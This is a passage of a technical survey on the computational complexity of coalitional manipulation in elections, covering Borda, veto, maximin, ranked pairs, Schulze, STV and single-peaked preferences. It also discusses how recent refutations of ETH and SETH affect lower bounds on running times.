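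The reductions produce very large elections. Permutation Sum is proved hard by a chain of reductions from 3-Partition through a scheduling problem. Given 3q integers between b and 2b that must be split into q triples, each with sum 4b, the chain produces k = 4q²b + 4qb important rivals. For example, six integers between 10 and 20 give 240 rivals, 160 of whom have the same capacity. Adding the dummy candidates gives an election with three outside voters and 307,441 candidates.

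### Two outside voters

With only two outside voters, two manipulators can always bring p to at least a tie. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* gives a method in which each manipulator reverses one outside vote and then moves p to the top. A vote and its reverse together give every candidate m points, and moving p up cannot help a rival, so no rival ends with more than 2m points, while the two manipulators alone give p 2m points. The same argument works for any unweighted coalition at least as large as the number of outside voters, because each additional manipulator gives p m points and no rival more.

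*New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* then gives one of the two outside votes a weight w. Reversing this vote still works for w ≤ 1, because a rival that gets s points from it before weighting gets ws + (m − s) points from the vote and its reverse, which is at most m. The problem is NP-hard for every rational w above 1. Since w = 2 is equivalent to having two copies of the weighted vote, the problem with three outside votes is NP-hard even when two of them are identical.

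The paper conjectures that the boundary is general, and that finding a manipulation is hard exactly when the manipulators weigh less in total than the other voters. Whether or not this is true, the number of outside voters does not help as a parameter, because unweighted Borda manipulation is NP-hard with five voters in total. It is therefore para-NP-hard even for t and the number of outside voters combined.

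Two other restrictions might make the two-manipulator case easier. Betzler and colleagues call a rival a strong opponent if its capacity is below m + 1. If there are no strong opponents, the manipulation succeeds when one manipulator ranks the rivals in any order and the other reverses it. They ask whether the problem is FPT in the number of strong opponents. Their reduction does not answer this, because it creates more strong opponents than there are integers in the 3-Partition instance. Davies and colleagues mention a conjecture by Gustav Nordh that the problem takes polynomial time when all capacities are different. The reduction from 3-Partition does not contradict it, since most of the rivals it creates share a capacity.

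### What each parameter achieves

In the following table, weights are written in binary and G is the largest capacity after the algorithm lowers any capacity that exceeds the most points a rival can receive.

| Parameter | Unweighted Borda | Weighted Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals m | FPT, by an integer program with (m − 1)² unknowns or by the corridor of running totals | Para-NP-hard, because two rivals are enough to encode Partition |
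| Manipulators t | Para-NP-hard, because two manipulators are enough to encode Permutation Sum | Para-NP-hard, because unweighted votes are a special case |
| m + t | FPT, by a count table in about m·(t + 1)^m steps | FPT, by a table of position sets in about m·2^(tm) steps |
| Largest capacity G | FPT, because t(m − 1) ≤ 2G in every election that the coalition can win | FPT, by the same inequality with the total weight in place of t |

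When the weights are small enough to write in unary, the dynamic programming table of points puts weighted Borda manipulation in XP parameterized by m. The number of rivals appears in the exponent of the running time, and a reduction from bin packing shows why it is hard to remove.

### The exponent in the score table

Bin packing asks whether items of given sizes fit into m bins of size B. Klaus Jansen, Stefan Kratsch, Dániel Marx and Ildikó Schlotter proved that the problem is W[1]-hard when parameterized by the number of bins, even if the sizes are written in unary. Bin packing is a special case of weighted manipulation under veto, with one rival candidate for each bin.

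Let A be the total size of the items. If A exceeds mB, they cannot fit. Otherwise, adding mB − A items of size 1 brings the total to mB. If the original items fit, the new ones fill the remaining space, so the original items fit if and only if the enlarged collection can fill every bin. Because B is in unary, this adds only polynomially many items.

Now build the election:

- One outside voter of weight B − 1 ranks p last, which gives each rival B − 1 points and p none.
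- For every item there is a manipulator whose weight is the item's size.
- The manipulators rank p first, and each vetoes one rival.

Let V(c) be the total weight of the manipulators who veto rival c. Then p finishes with mB points and c with (B − 1) + mB − V(c), so p beats c exactly when V(c) is at least B. The manipulators weigh mB in total and there are m rivals, so p wins only if every V(c) equals B. The vetoes then correspond to a packing that fills every bin, and any such packing gives votes that make p win.

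For example, items of sizes 6, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2 go into three bins of size 10. Their total is 24, so the reduction adds six items of size 1. The outside voter has weight 9.

| Rival | Weights of the manipulators who veto it | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6, 4 | 9 + 30 − 10 = 29 |
| b | 5, 3, 2 | 29 |
| c | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 29 |

Candidate p wins with 30 points. Four items of size 6 also total 24, but two of them would have to share a bin, so the corresponding coalition cannot elect p.

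The reduction turns m bins into m rivals, so the parameter does not change. Unless FPT = W[1], weighted veto manipulation with small weights therefore has no algorithm with running time f(m) times a polynomial. The table of points works the same way for every scoring rule, so under the same assumption, no improvement that covers every scoring rule can remove m from the exponent.

The reduction does not settle the question for Borda with small weights. Under veto, a manipulator only chooses which rival to put last, and this corresponds to choosing a bin. Under Borda, she also has to order the others, and each position is worth a different number of points, so a hardness proof would have to control those points as well.

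The hardness depends on having many different weights. If the items have only d distinct sizes, the problem can be written as an integer program with d·m variables, one for the number of items of each size in each bin. The problem is therefore FPT for d and m combined.

### Kernels

Kernelisation, the shrinking of instances, is closely related to fixed-parameter tractability (FPT). Suppose an algorithm takes at most f(k)·N^c steps on inputs of size N with parameter k, and we run it for N^(c+1) steps. If it finishes, we can replace the instance with a tiny one that has the same answer. If it does not, N must be less than f(k), so the instance is already small enough to be a kernel. Every FPT problem therefore has a kernel, but its size may be as large as f(k).

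Conversely, a problem with a kernel is not para-NP-hard unless P = NP. If weighted Borda had a kernel whose size depended only on m, all elections with two rivals would shrink to a fixed size, and looking up the answer would solve Partition in polynomial time. For the same reason, unweighted Borda has no kernel whose size depends only on t unless P = NP.

*Kernelization Complexity of Possible Winner and Coalitional Manipulation Problems in Voting*, by Palash Dey, Neeldhara Misra and Y. Narahari, proves that unweighted Borda has a polynomial kernel when t is polynomial in m. The proof builds the kernel by narrowing the range of the scores. If a rival starts more than t·m − 1 points ahead of p, the coalition cannot win outright and the answer is no. If a rival starts behind p, the algorithm can safely raise its score to p's, because each manipulator gives m points to p and at most m − 1 to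 any rival. All scores then lie within t·m points of each other.

The kernel includes an extra candidate whose score is so low that every manipulator can safely rank it second. This candidate makes first place worth one more point in each coalition vote, so the algorithm lowers p's initial score by t to compensate. A general construction then produces the required score differences with a number of votes polynomial in m and t.

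The situation is different for the possible-winner problem, in which some voters have revealed only part of their rankings and the question is whether these can be completed so that p wins. Manipulation is the special case in which every vote is either complete or blank. Dey and colleagues prove that, for Borda and many other rules, the possible-winner problem has no polynomial kernel in the number of candidates unless coNP ⊆ NP/poly. That inclusion would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes above NP, to its third level, which most researchers consider unlikely.

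The proof starts from Set Cover, with r elements and a limit of k sets. The election has 2r + 3 candidates: one for each element, r fillers, p, and two special candidates d and w. Each set S becomes a partial vote that ranks d first, then the elements of S, then enough fillers to make up r candidates, and then w. However, the voter has not said how w compares with the candidates above it. Moving w to the top pushes each of them down one place and costs each one point. Complete votes set the scores as follows:

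- d starts k − 1 points ahead of p, so w must move to the top in at least k votes.
- w starts just far enough behind p to do this in k votes and no more.
- Each element starts level with p, so it must lose a point in at least one vote.

So p can win exactly when some k sets cover all the elements.

Each voter's partial vote can encode a different set, and r elements have 2^r subsets, so an instance with few candidates can still contain a lot of information. Blank votes are identical, so once the algorithm has the capacities, the only other input it needs is the number of manipulators. With two manipulators and twenty rivals, each capacity is between 0 and 38, so 120 bits are enough to describe the whole problem.

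### What the refutation of ETH changes

Many lower bounds on running times used to rest on ETH or on its strong form, SETH. SETH states that for every ε > 0 there is a k such that k-SAT, with k variables per clause, has no algorithm that runs in time 2^((1−ε)n) on n variables. As the blog Computational Complexity reports, OpenAI's algorithm refutes SETH along with ETH. It solves k-SAT for every fixed k in time

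2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

up to a polynomial factor. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes ETH independently, with an algorithm whose core an internal Claude model found without human input. By the end of November there was also a simpler refutation, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

Jansen and colleagues had also used ETH to show that bin packing with m bins and sizes in unary has no algorithm with running time f(m)·N^(o(m/log m)). This meant that the exponent of the score table was close to optimal, at least for veto. Their argument no longer supports this bound, so it does not rule out an exponent such as √m. The W[1]-hardness proof does not use ETH, so an f(m)·N^c algorithm with constant c would still imply FPT = W[1].

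**Subset Sum.** Two arguments for lower bounds on Subset Sum no longer hold. The first was that ETH implied that no algorithm solves Subset Sum with n numbers in time 2^(o(n)), and therefore that none solves weighted Borda with two rivals in time 2^(o(t)). In the second, Amir Abboud, Karl Bringmann, Danny Hermelin and Dvir Shabtay derived from SETH in 2019 that no algorithm solves Subset Sum in T^(1−ε)·2^(o(n)) steps for a target T, so a subset-sum table could hardly be improved.

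The new 3-SAT algorithm does not help here because the encoding is too large. If t manipulators have weights with b binary digits, a formula that adds up the weights needs on the order of t·b variables. The algorithm can then beat 2^(t/2), the best known running time for large weights, only if b is smaller than about √log t. But with weights that small, the table of points has only polynomially many entries, so 3-SAT is not needed.

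A slightly weaker lower bound holds under an older assumption. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. The hypothesis is that no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any ε > 0. The new algorithms do not refute it, because √log n grows more slowly than any power of n.

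Brunner and colleagues show that if a polynomial-time reduction turns formulas with s variables and clauses into instances whose parameter k is at most about s^β, then the hypothesis rules out algorithms with running time 2^(k^(1/β−ε)), up to polynomial factors. The textbook reduction from 3-SAT to Subset Sum uses two numbers per variable and two per clause, so β = 1. Combined with the reduction from Partition, this excludes a running time of 2^(t^(1−ε)) for weighted Borda with two rivals. The method cannot distinguish exponents that differ only by a logarithmic factor, such as t and t/log t.

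Researchers had derived FPT ≠ W[1] from ETH through the class M[1], which lies between FPT and W[1]. Molter explains that FPT ≠ M[1] is equivalent to a version of ETH that the new algorithms also refute. So FPT = M[1], but W[1] may still be larger. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT does not immediately give one for Clique. Encoding k vertices of an n-vertex graph in binary takes only k·log n variables, but each missing edge then needs a clause whose length grows with log n, and splitting these clauses into short ones adds too many variables.

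Molter also discusses the k×k Clique Hypothesis, a proposed replacement for ETH. Given a graph whose vertices form a k×k grid, the task is to find a clique with one vertex from each row. Trying all k^k selections takes 2^(O(k log k)) steps, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm takes only 2^(o(k log k)). It implies that FPT ≠ W[1] and that Clique has no f(k)·n^(o(k)) algorithm. How much of the bin-packing bound the hypothesis could restore depends on how many bins a reduction needs for a clique of size k. If the reduction needs on the order of k² bins, the hypothesis would exclude exponents that grow more slowly than √m.

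The refutation also affects Yang's question of whether unweighted Borda has an algorithm that is single-exponential in m for coalitions of any size. The corridor method takes 2^(O(m log m)) steps and is based on a general technique for integer programs with few constraints. Under ETH, no algorithm could solve such programs with p equations in time 2^(o(p log p)), so the general technique seemed to have reached its limit. Assuming FPT ≠ W[1], Molter rules out only time 2^(o(p)), and only for algorithms whose speed-up sets in at a computable point. ETH therefore no longer rules out a single-exponential method for all such programs, and such a method would answer Yang's question.

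P ≠ NP is enough, without ETH, to rule out FPT algorithms for the para-NP-hard cases in the table of parameters, and for the arguments against kernels for t and for m with weights. It also rules out an FPTAS for weighted veto with an unbounded number of candidates. For egalitarian committees, the W[1]- and W[2]-hardness results rule out FPT algorithms only under the assumptions FPT ≠ W[1] and FPT ≠ W[2], respectively.

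### The 3-SAT algorithm and two manipulators

Because two-manipulator Borda is in NP, one can express it as a 3-SAT formula and run the new algorithm on that formula. Whether this is faster than a table depends on the number of variables. Specifying one vote on m rivals takes log₂(m!) bits, roughly m·log m, so a formula whose variables spell out the votes needs at least that many variables. This bound is optimistic, because the formula must also ensure, using clauses of fixed length, that no two rivals share a position. One way is to include a circuit that sorts the positions and checks the result, which takes on the order of m·log² m variables. A simpler formula has one variable for each combination of rival, position and vote.

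| Variables in the formula | Number, up to a constant | Exponent of the running time, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Votes only | m log m | m·√log m·log log m |
| Votes and a sorting circuit | m log² m | m·(log m)^1.5·log log m |
| One per rival, position and vote | m² | m²·log log m/√log m |

Trying every first vote and completing it greedily has an exponent of m log m, while the count table and Björklund's determinant algorithm have exponents proportional to m. Solving the formula with a sorting circuit is therefore slower than trying every first vote. Only the formula in the first row is faster than that, and it is still slower than the count table. To match 2^O(m), a formula could have at most about m·√log m/log log m variables. That is too few to write down even one vote, so the formula would have to describe a solution in some other way.

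*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for graph problems in which each vertex must point to a partner or a parent. The natural encodings use on the order of n log n variables for n vertices, and the paper's new bounds do not give subexponential time for them.

The algorithm has no practical use for elections. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

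The known hardness proofs do not rule out a base smaller than 2 in the 2^m running time, or even an exponent that grows more slowly than m. They start from 3-Partition with 3q integers, which a table over subsets solves in about 2^(3q) steps. The reduction produces more than 4q² rivals, so 3q is less than 1.5·√m. An algorithm for two-manipulator Borda that took 2^(1.5·√m) steps would therefore not give a faster way to solve 3-Partition, so this chain of reductions cannot rule it out.

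## Voting rules without additive scores, and restricted preferences

Under a scoring rule, each ballot adds a known number of points to every rival, so a table can track the coalition's progress with one total per rival. Other rules compare candidates in pairs or eliminate them one at a time. Under these rules, a candidate's result also depends on where the ballots rank the other candidates, so each state has to record more information.

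### The margin of every pair

The margin of x over y is the total weight of the voters who prefer x to y, minus the weight of those who prefer y to x. Copeland's rule scores candidates by the pairwise contests they win and lose. Maximin scores a candidate by its support in its weakest pairwise contest.

A table that adds one ballot at a time must record these margins. If every manipulator ranks p first, the margins of p are known in advance, so the table only needs the margins for the m(m − 1)/2 pairs of rivals. With unweighted votes, between 0 and t manipulators rank rival a above rival b, so there are at most (t + 1)^(m(m−1)/2) vectors for each prefix. With five rivals, each vector has ten coordinates, compared with four in the table of points. With twenty manipulators as well, the bound is about 1.7·10^13 vectors, compared with 43 million for the table of points.

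The matrix of position counts does not determine the pairwise margins. The ballots p>a>b>c, p>b>c>a and p>c>a>b have the same matrix as the three other rankings with p on top. But in the first set a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and in the second all three results are reversed.

Conitzer and colleagues proved that weighted maximin manipulation is NP-complete with four or more candidates and solvable in polynomial time with three. A short reduction from Partition shows why the four-candidate case is hard. Given positive integers with sum 2K, the manipulators' weights are these integers and K, for a total of 3K. Three groups of outside voters, each with total weight 2K, vote a>b>c>p, b>c>a>p and c>a>b>p, except that one voter of weight 1 moves p to the top.

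With the coalition's support, p has 3K + 1 in every contest. Before the coalition votes, each rival has 2K in its weakest contest, which is a against c, b against a, and c against b. For p to win alone, each rival can gain at most K there. But every ballot must rank a above c, b above a, or c above b, or its order would be circular. Since the weights total 3K, they must split into three groups of exactly K. The added number forms one group by itself, and the other two groups give a solution to Partition. The manipulators have to cast different ballots, so no single ranking can replace the table.

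In the results of Conitzer and colleagues for other rules, complexity does not divide neatly between additive and pairwise rules. Weighted manipulation is NP-complete with three or more candidates for Borda and veto, four or more for Copeland, and seven or more for a knockout cup whose schedule is drawn at random after the vote. If the schedule is known beforehand, manipulating the cup takes polynomial time for any number of candidates. Gaspers, Kalinowski and colleagues (2013) note in *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* that the three-candidate problem for Copeland is polynomial if p must win alone but NP-hard if p may share the win.

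### Ranked pairs and identical ballots

Ranked pairs settles the contests between pairs of candidates from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any pair whose order earlier decisions already imply. The candidate at the top of the finished ranking wins.

Even with a fixed number of candidates, the number of possible sets of margins grows with the number of voters. Hemaspaandra and colleagues therefore enumerate patterns of victory rather than margins. Each pattern specifies what happens in every round, and they use an integer program to check whether some ballots produce it. The number of patterns depends only on the number of candidates, so bribery and unweighted manipulation are FPT in that number.

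Their result for weighted votes also requires few distinct manipulator weights, a restriction they justify with their NP-completeness theorem for five or more candidates. That theorem is false unless P = NP, because the manipulators can always cast identical ballots.

Suppose the coalition has made p win, and let R be the full ranking that the rule produces. If all the manipulators vote R instead, margins that agree with R can only grow and margins against R can only shrink. If the rule skipped a contest that went against R, it did so because earlier contests, with margins at least as large, formed a chain that implied the opposite order. Those earlier contests still come first after the change, with ties broken in the same fixed order, so the rule skips the same contest again. The result is still R, and p still wins.

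The coalition therefore needs to try only the m! rankings with p on top, casting its full weight for each in turn. This takes polynomial time for any fixed number of candidates, however many different weights there are. Hemaspaandra and colleagues use identical ballots to solve the case of up to four candidates.

Their five-candidate reduction fails at one step. Candidate p, whose rivals are a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂, is supposed to win when the integers split evenly. In that case the proof relies on the rule placing b₁ over a₂, a₂ over b₂, b₂ over a₁ and a₁ over b₁, but these four decisions form a cycle. The rule must skip one of them, and b₁ or b₂ ends up above p.

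Lirong Xia and colleagues proved in 2009 that manipulation under ranked pairs is NP-hard even for a single manipulator when the number of candidates is unbounded.

### Schulze's rule without a table

Schulze's rule, which Debian and the Wikimedia Foundation use, also starts from the margins. A path from x to y is a chain of contests, and its strength is the smallest margin along it. Candidate x wins if, for every y, the strongest path from x to y is at least as strong as the strongest path from y to x.

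Suppose two voters vote b>a>p, two vote a>p>b and one votes p>b>a. Then a beats p by 3, p beats b by 1 and b beats a by 1. If two manipulators vote p>b>a, a beats p by only 1, while p beats b by 3 and b beats a by 3. The path from p through b to a has strength 3 and the path from a to p has strength 1, so p wins. If the manipulators vote p>a>b instead, b no longer beats a, so p has no path to a and loses.

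Gaspers and colleagues proved that if a coalition can succeed under Schulze's rule, it can do so with identical ballots, even when its members' weights differ. With a fixed number of candidates, trying every possible ballot therefore takes polynomial time. For unweighted votes, they also gave a polynomial-time algorithm for any number of candidates. It maintains upper bounds on the strengths of paths back to p. One of its rules lowers a bound by only 2 at a time, so with large weights the number of steps can be exponential in the length of the input, as with the subset-sum table.

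Müller and Kosub (2018), in *A Note on the Complexity of Manipulating Weighted Schulze Voting*, removed this dependence by lowering each bound directly to its next useful value. Let W be the coalition's total weight. For each rival x, their algorithm keeps a number U(x) that must exceed the strength of every path from x to p in a successful manipulation. Two rules lower these numbers:

- A path from p to x counts for no more than U(y) if it passes through y. If both the rest of this path and x's path back to p were at least as strong as U(y), then y would have a path to p that its bound excludes. The algorithm computes the strongest path from p to x with all margins raised by W and these limits applied, and lowers U(x) to its strength.
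- If y beats x by at least U(y) even when the whole coalition opposes y, then x cannot have a path to p of strength U(y) or more, because y could use it. If U(x) is larger than U(y), the algorithm lowers it to U(y).

When neither rule applies, p can win alone exactly when, for every rival x, U(x) is greater than x's outside margin over p minus W. If so, all manipulators rank the rivals by decreasing U and order those with equal bounds along strong paths from p. In the five-voter election with W = 2, both bounds end at 3. The outside margins over p, minus W, are 1 for a and −3 for b, so p can win alone. The only strong path goes from p to b to a, which gives the ballot p>b>a.

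Each bound can take only about m² different values, so the algorithm lowers the m bounds at most about m³ times. Each step takes about m² operations, for a total of O(m⁵). The algorithm needs no table because it never has to store how different manipulators have voted.

### Single transferable vote: a search over eliminations

Single transferable vote (STV) eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places in each round and transfers each of that candidate's ballots to the next remaining candidate listed on it. John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that manipulating STV is NP-complete even for a single manipulator when the number of candidates is not fixed.

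The search by Conitzer and colleagues simulates the rounds and postpones every decision about her ballot until it matters. Let c₁ be the candidate who would go out without her support, and c₂ the one who would go out if she supported c₁. If these are the same candidate, she cannot change the round. Otherwise the search branches:

- She lets c₁ go, and her ballot remains uncommitted.
- She rescues c₁, so c₂ goes out instead. Her ballot now supports c₁ until a later round eliminates it.

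The first option leaves her free because her vote can meanwhile count for a candidate she will rescue later. That candidate is not last in the current round, so the extra vote does not affect the round's outcome. The second option leaves her no choices for at least one round.

Let T(k) be the largest number of calls for k remaining candidates when her ballot is free, and T₀(k) the number when it is committed. Then

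T(k) ≤ 1 + T(k − 1) + T₀(k − 1) and T₀(k) ≤ 1 + T(k − 1),

so T(k) ≤ 2 + T(k − 1) + T(k − 2). Adding 2 to both sides shows that T(k) + 2 grows no faster than the Fibonacci numbers. A solution of the form x^k must satisfy x² = x + 1, which gives the base (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.62. For ten candidates, 1.62^10 is about 123, compared with 3.6 million rankings.

The following family of elections reaches this rate. Candidate i has i first places, ballots transfer to the strongest candidate, and the manipulator's weight is slightly more than 1. Her support delays the weakest candidate's elimination by exactly one round, which swaps two neighbours in the elimination order. The number of ways to choose non-overlapping pairs of neighbours is a Fibonacci number.

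The outside voters' support in any round depends only on which candidates remain. A table could therefore have an entry for each combination of a set of remaining candidates and a candidate the manipulator might be supporting. With r candidates there are 2^r sets, and the search reaches only some of them, so filling the whole table would take longer than the search.

Manipulating STV is NP-complete with three or more candidates when voters are weighted, because a coalition can divide its support. Given integers with sum 2K, let each manipulator's weight be twice one of the integers. For some C above 4K, let C voters vote a>p>b, and let C − 2K + 1 voters each vote p>a>b and b>a>p. Candidate a would beat p in a final, so a must be eliminated first. Both p and b then need more than C first places, so each needs at least 2K from the coalition. The coalition's total weight is 4K, so it must split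 evenly. If it does, a's votes transfer to p, who wins the final. Half of the coalition's weight has to rank b first, which is never necessary under a scoring rule.

### Single-peaked preferences

Duncan Black introduced single-peaked preferences in 1948. The candidates lie on a line, for instance from left to right in politics, and on each side of her favourite, a voter likes candidates less the further away they are. Most papers require the manipulators' ballots to be single-peaked on the same line. Yang (2015), in *Manipulation with Bounded Single-Peaked Width*, observes that their ballots would otherwise reveal them as manipulators.

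Restricting voters to single-peaked preferences can remove the choice that makes a problem hard. In the Partition reduction for weighted Borda, the outside votes a>b>p and b>a>p are single-peaked on the line a, b, p. But the only single-peaked ballot with p on top is p>b>a, so the manipulators cannot divide their second-place points between a and b. *The Shield that Never Was* (2009), by Piotr Faliszewski and colleagues, proves that manipulating weighted Borda with three candidates takes polynomial time in single-peaked elections.

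In the remaining case, p lies between a and b. No outside voter then ranks p last, so p has at least one point per unit of outside weight, and the weaker rival has at most one on average. If every manipulator ranks p first and the weaker rival second, the weaker rival stays behind p and the stronger rival gains nothing. No other ballots can do better. However, Yang reports that manipulating weighted Borda is NP-hard again with four candidates.

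For maximin, all single-peaked ballots with p on top produce the same scores, so the coalition has nothing to decide. This is because a candidate's weakest contest is always against one of its neighbours on the line, and every such ballot ranks two neighbours in the same order, with the one nearer to p first. Yang proves that weighted Copeland manipulation is also solvable in polynomial time under this restriction, for any number of candidates.

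STV shows no such improvement. The three-candidate election above is already single-peaked on the line b, a, p, and the manipulators need only the ballots p>a>b and b>a>p. Toby Walsh showed in 2007 that weighted STV remains NP-hard to manipulate under this restriction. If a candidate counts as a winner whenever some way of breaking the ties in each round elects it, even recognising a winner is NP-hard. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) lists as open whether restricting votes to be single-peaked makes this problem easy.

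### Borda on a line: growing a block around p

Moving p to the top of a ballot with a simple swap may produce a ranking that doesn't fit the line. The candidates ranked above p all lie next to each other on one side of it. Yang and Guo put p first, then these candidates in order of their distance from p, and leave the rest of the ballot unchanged. Some rivals may move up, but p moves up further than any of them, so it still wins.

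Once p is on top, the candidates placed so far form a block containing p, with no gaps. If the ballot ranked two candidates above one that lies between them, the voter's preference would fall and then rise along the line. The next position can therefore go only to the block's left or right neighbour. With two rivals on each side of p, this leaves 6 possible ballots instead of 24.

A single manipulator fills her ballot from the top, at each step placing either neighbour of the candidates already placed if its capacity allows. If both fit, she can safely choose the left one, because any successful ballot that places right-hand candidates first stays successful when she moves the left neighbour ahead of them. The move lowers their points and keeps the order on each side. She makes at most two checks per position, so the algorithm takes O(m) time.

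For two manipulators, Yang and Guo fill both ballots together. If one neighbour can take the next position in both ballots, it gets both; otherwise the two neighbours must take one each. A rival placed in only one ballot has a known remaining capacity, so the algorithm gives it the highest position it can still take in the other ballot. Any positions above that go to candidates from the other side. The algorithm also takes O(m) time.

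Suppose the line is a, b, p, c, d, and three voters vote b>a>p>c>d while three vote c>d>p>b>a. The Borda scores are 15 for b and c, 12 for p and 9 for a and d. Two manipulators raise p to 20, which leaves b and c a capacity of 4 each. Neither can take the 3 points for second place in both ballots, so each takes them in one. Each can then take only 1 more point, and a and d fill the positions above them:

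| Points | First ballot | Second ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | p | p |
| 3 | b | c |
| 2 | a | d |
| 1 | c | b |
| 0 | d | a |

Candidate p wins with 20 points against 19 each for b and c. With four voters on each side instead of three, the capacities of b and c fall to 3. If one ballot gives b its 3 points, the other must rank b last, below a, which is not allowed under the line restriction. Without the restriction, the manipulators could vote p>b>a>d>c and p>c>d>a>b and win by one point. The restriction makes the problem easier to solve, but it also prevents a coalition from winning when it otherwise could.

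### Single-peaked width

Real elections are rarely exactly single-peaked. Yang measures how far an election deviates by grouping candidates whom every voter ranks in adjacent positions, such as members of one party. If treating each group as one candidate makes the election single-peaked, the width of that grouping is the size of its largest group. The single-peaked width k is the smallest width that any such grouping achieves. Denis Cornaz and colleagues showed how to compute it in polynomial time.

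Yang proves that Borda manipulation by two manipulators is FPT in k. The algorithm places whole groups of candidates the way Yang and Guo place single candidates. A group's place in the two ballots gives all its members the same number of points. Subtracting these points from the members' capacities leaves an ordinary problem with two interchangeable manipulators. The algorithm can solve this by trying all orders of the group's members in the two ballots, at most k!² combinations, or by using a table of position sets, which takes O*(8^k) time. A table of counts lowers this to O*(3^k).

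Yang gives FPT algorithms for unweighted maximin and Copeland, with k and t as the combined parameter. Under maximin, a candidate's score depends only on its own group and on one member of each neighbouring group. The coalition can therefore first choose the orders of p's group that give p the highest score, then search each of the other groups separately, with at most k!^t combinations per group. It is open whether k alone would be enough.

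Borda with three or more manipulators is a more basic gap, since it is open even for ordinary single-peaked elections, where k = 1. Yang and Guo left it open in 2013, Yang's summary still listed it as open in 2015, and no later paper appears to have settled it. With two ballots, if neither neighbour can take the next position in both, each must take it in one. With three ballots, the left neighbour might take it in one or two, and the algorithm has no rule for choosing.
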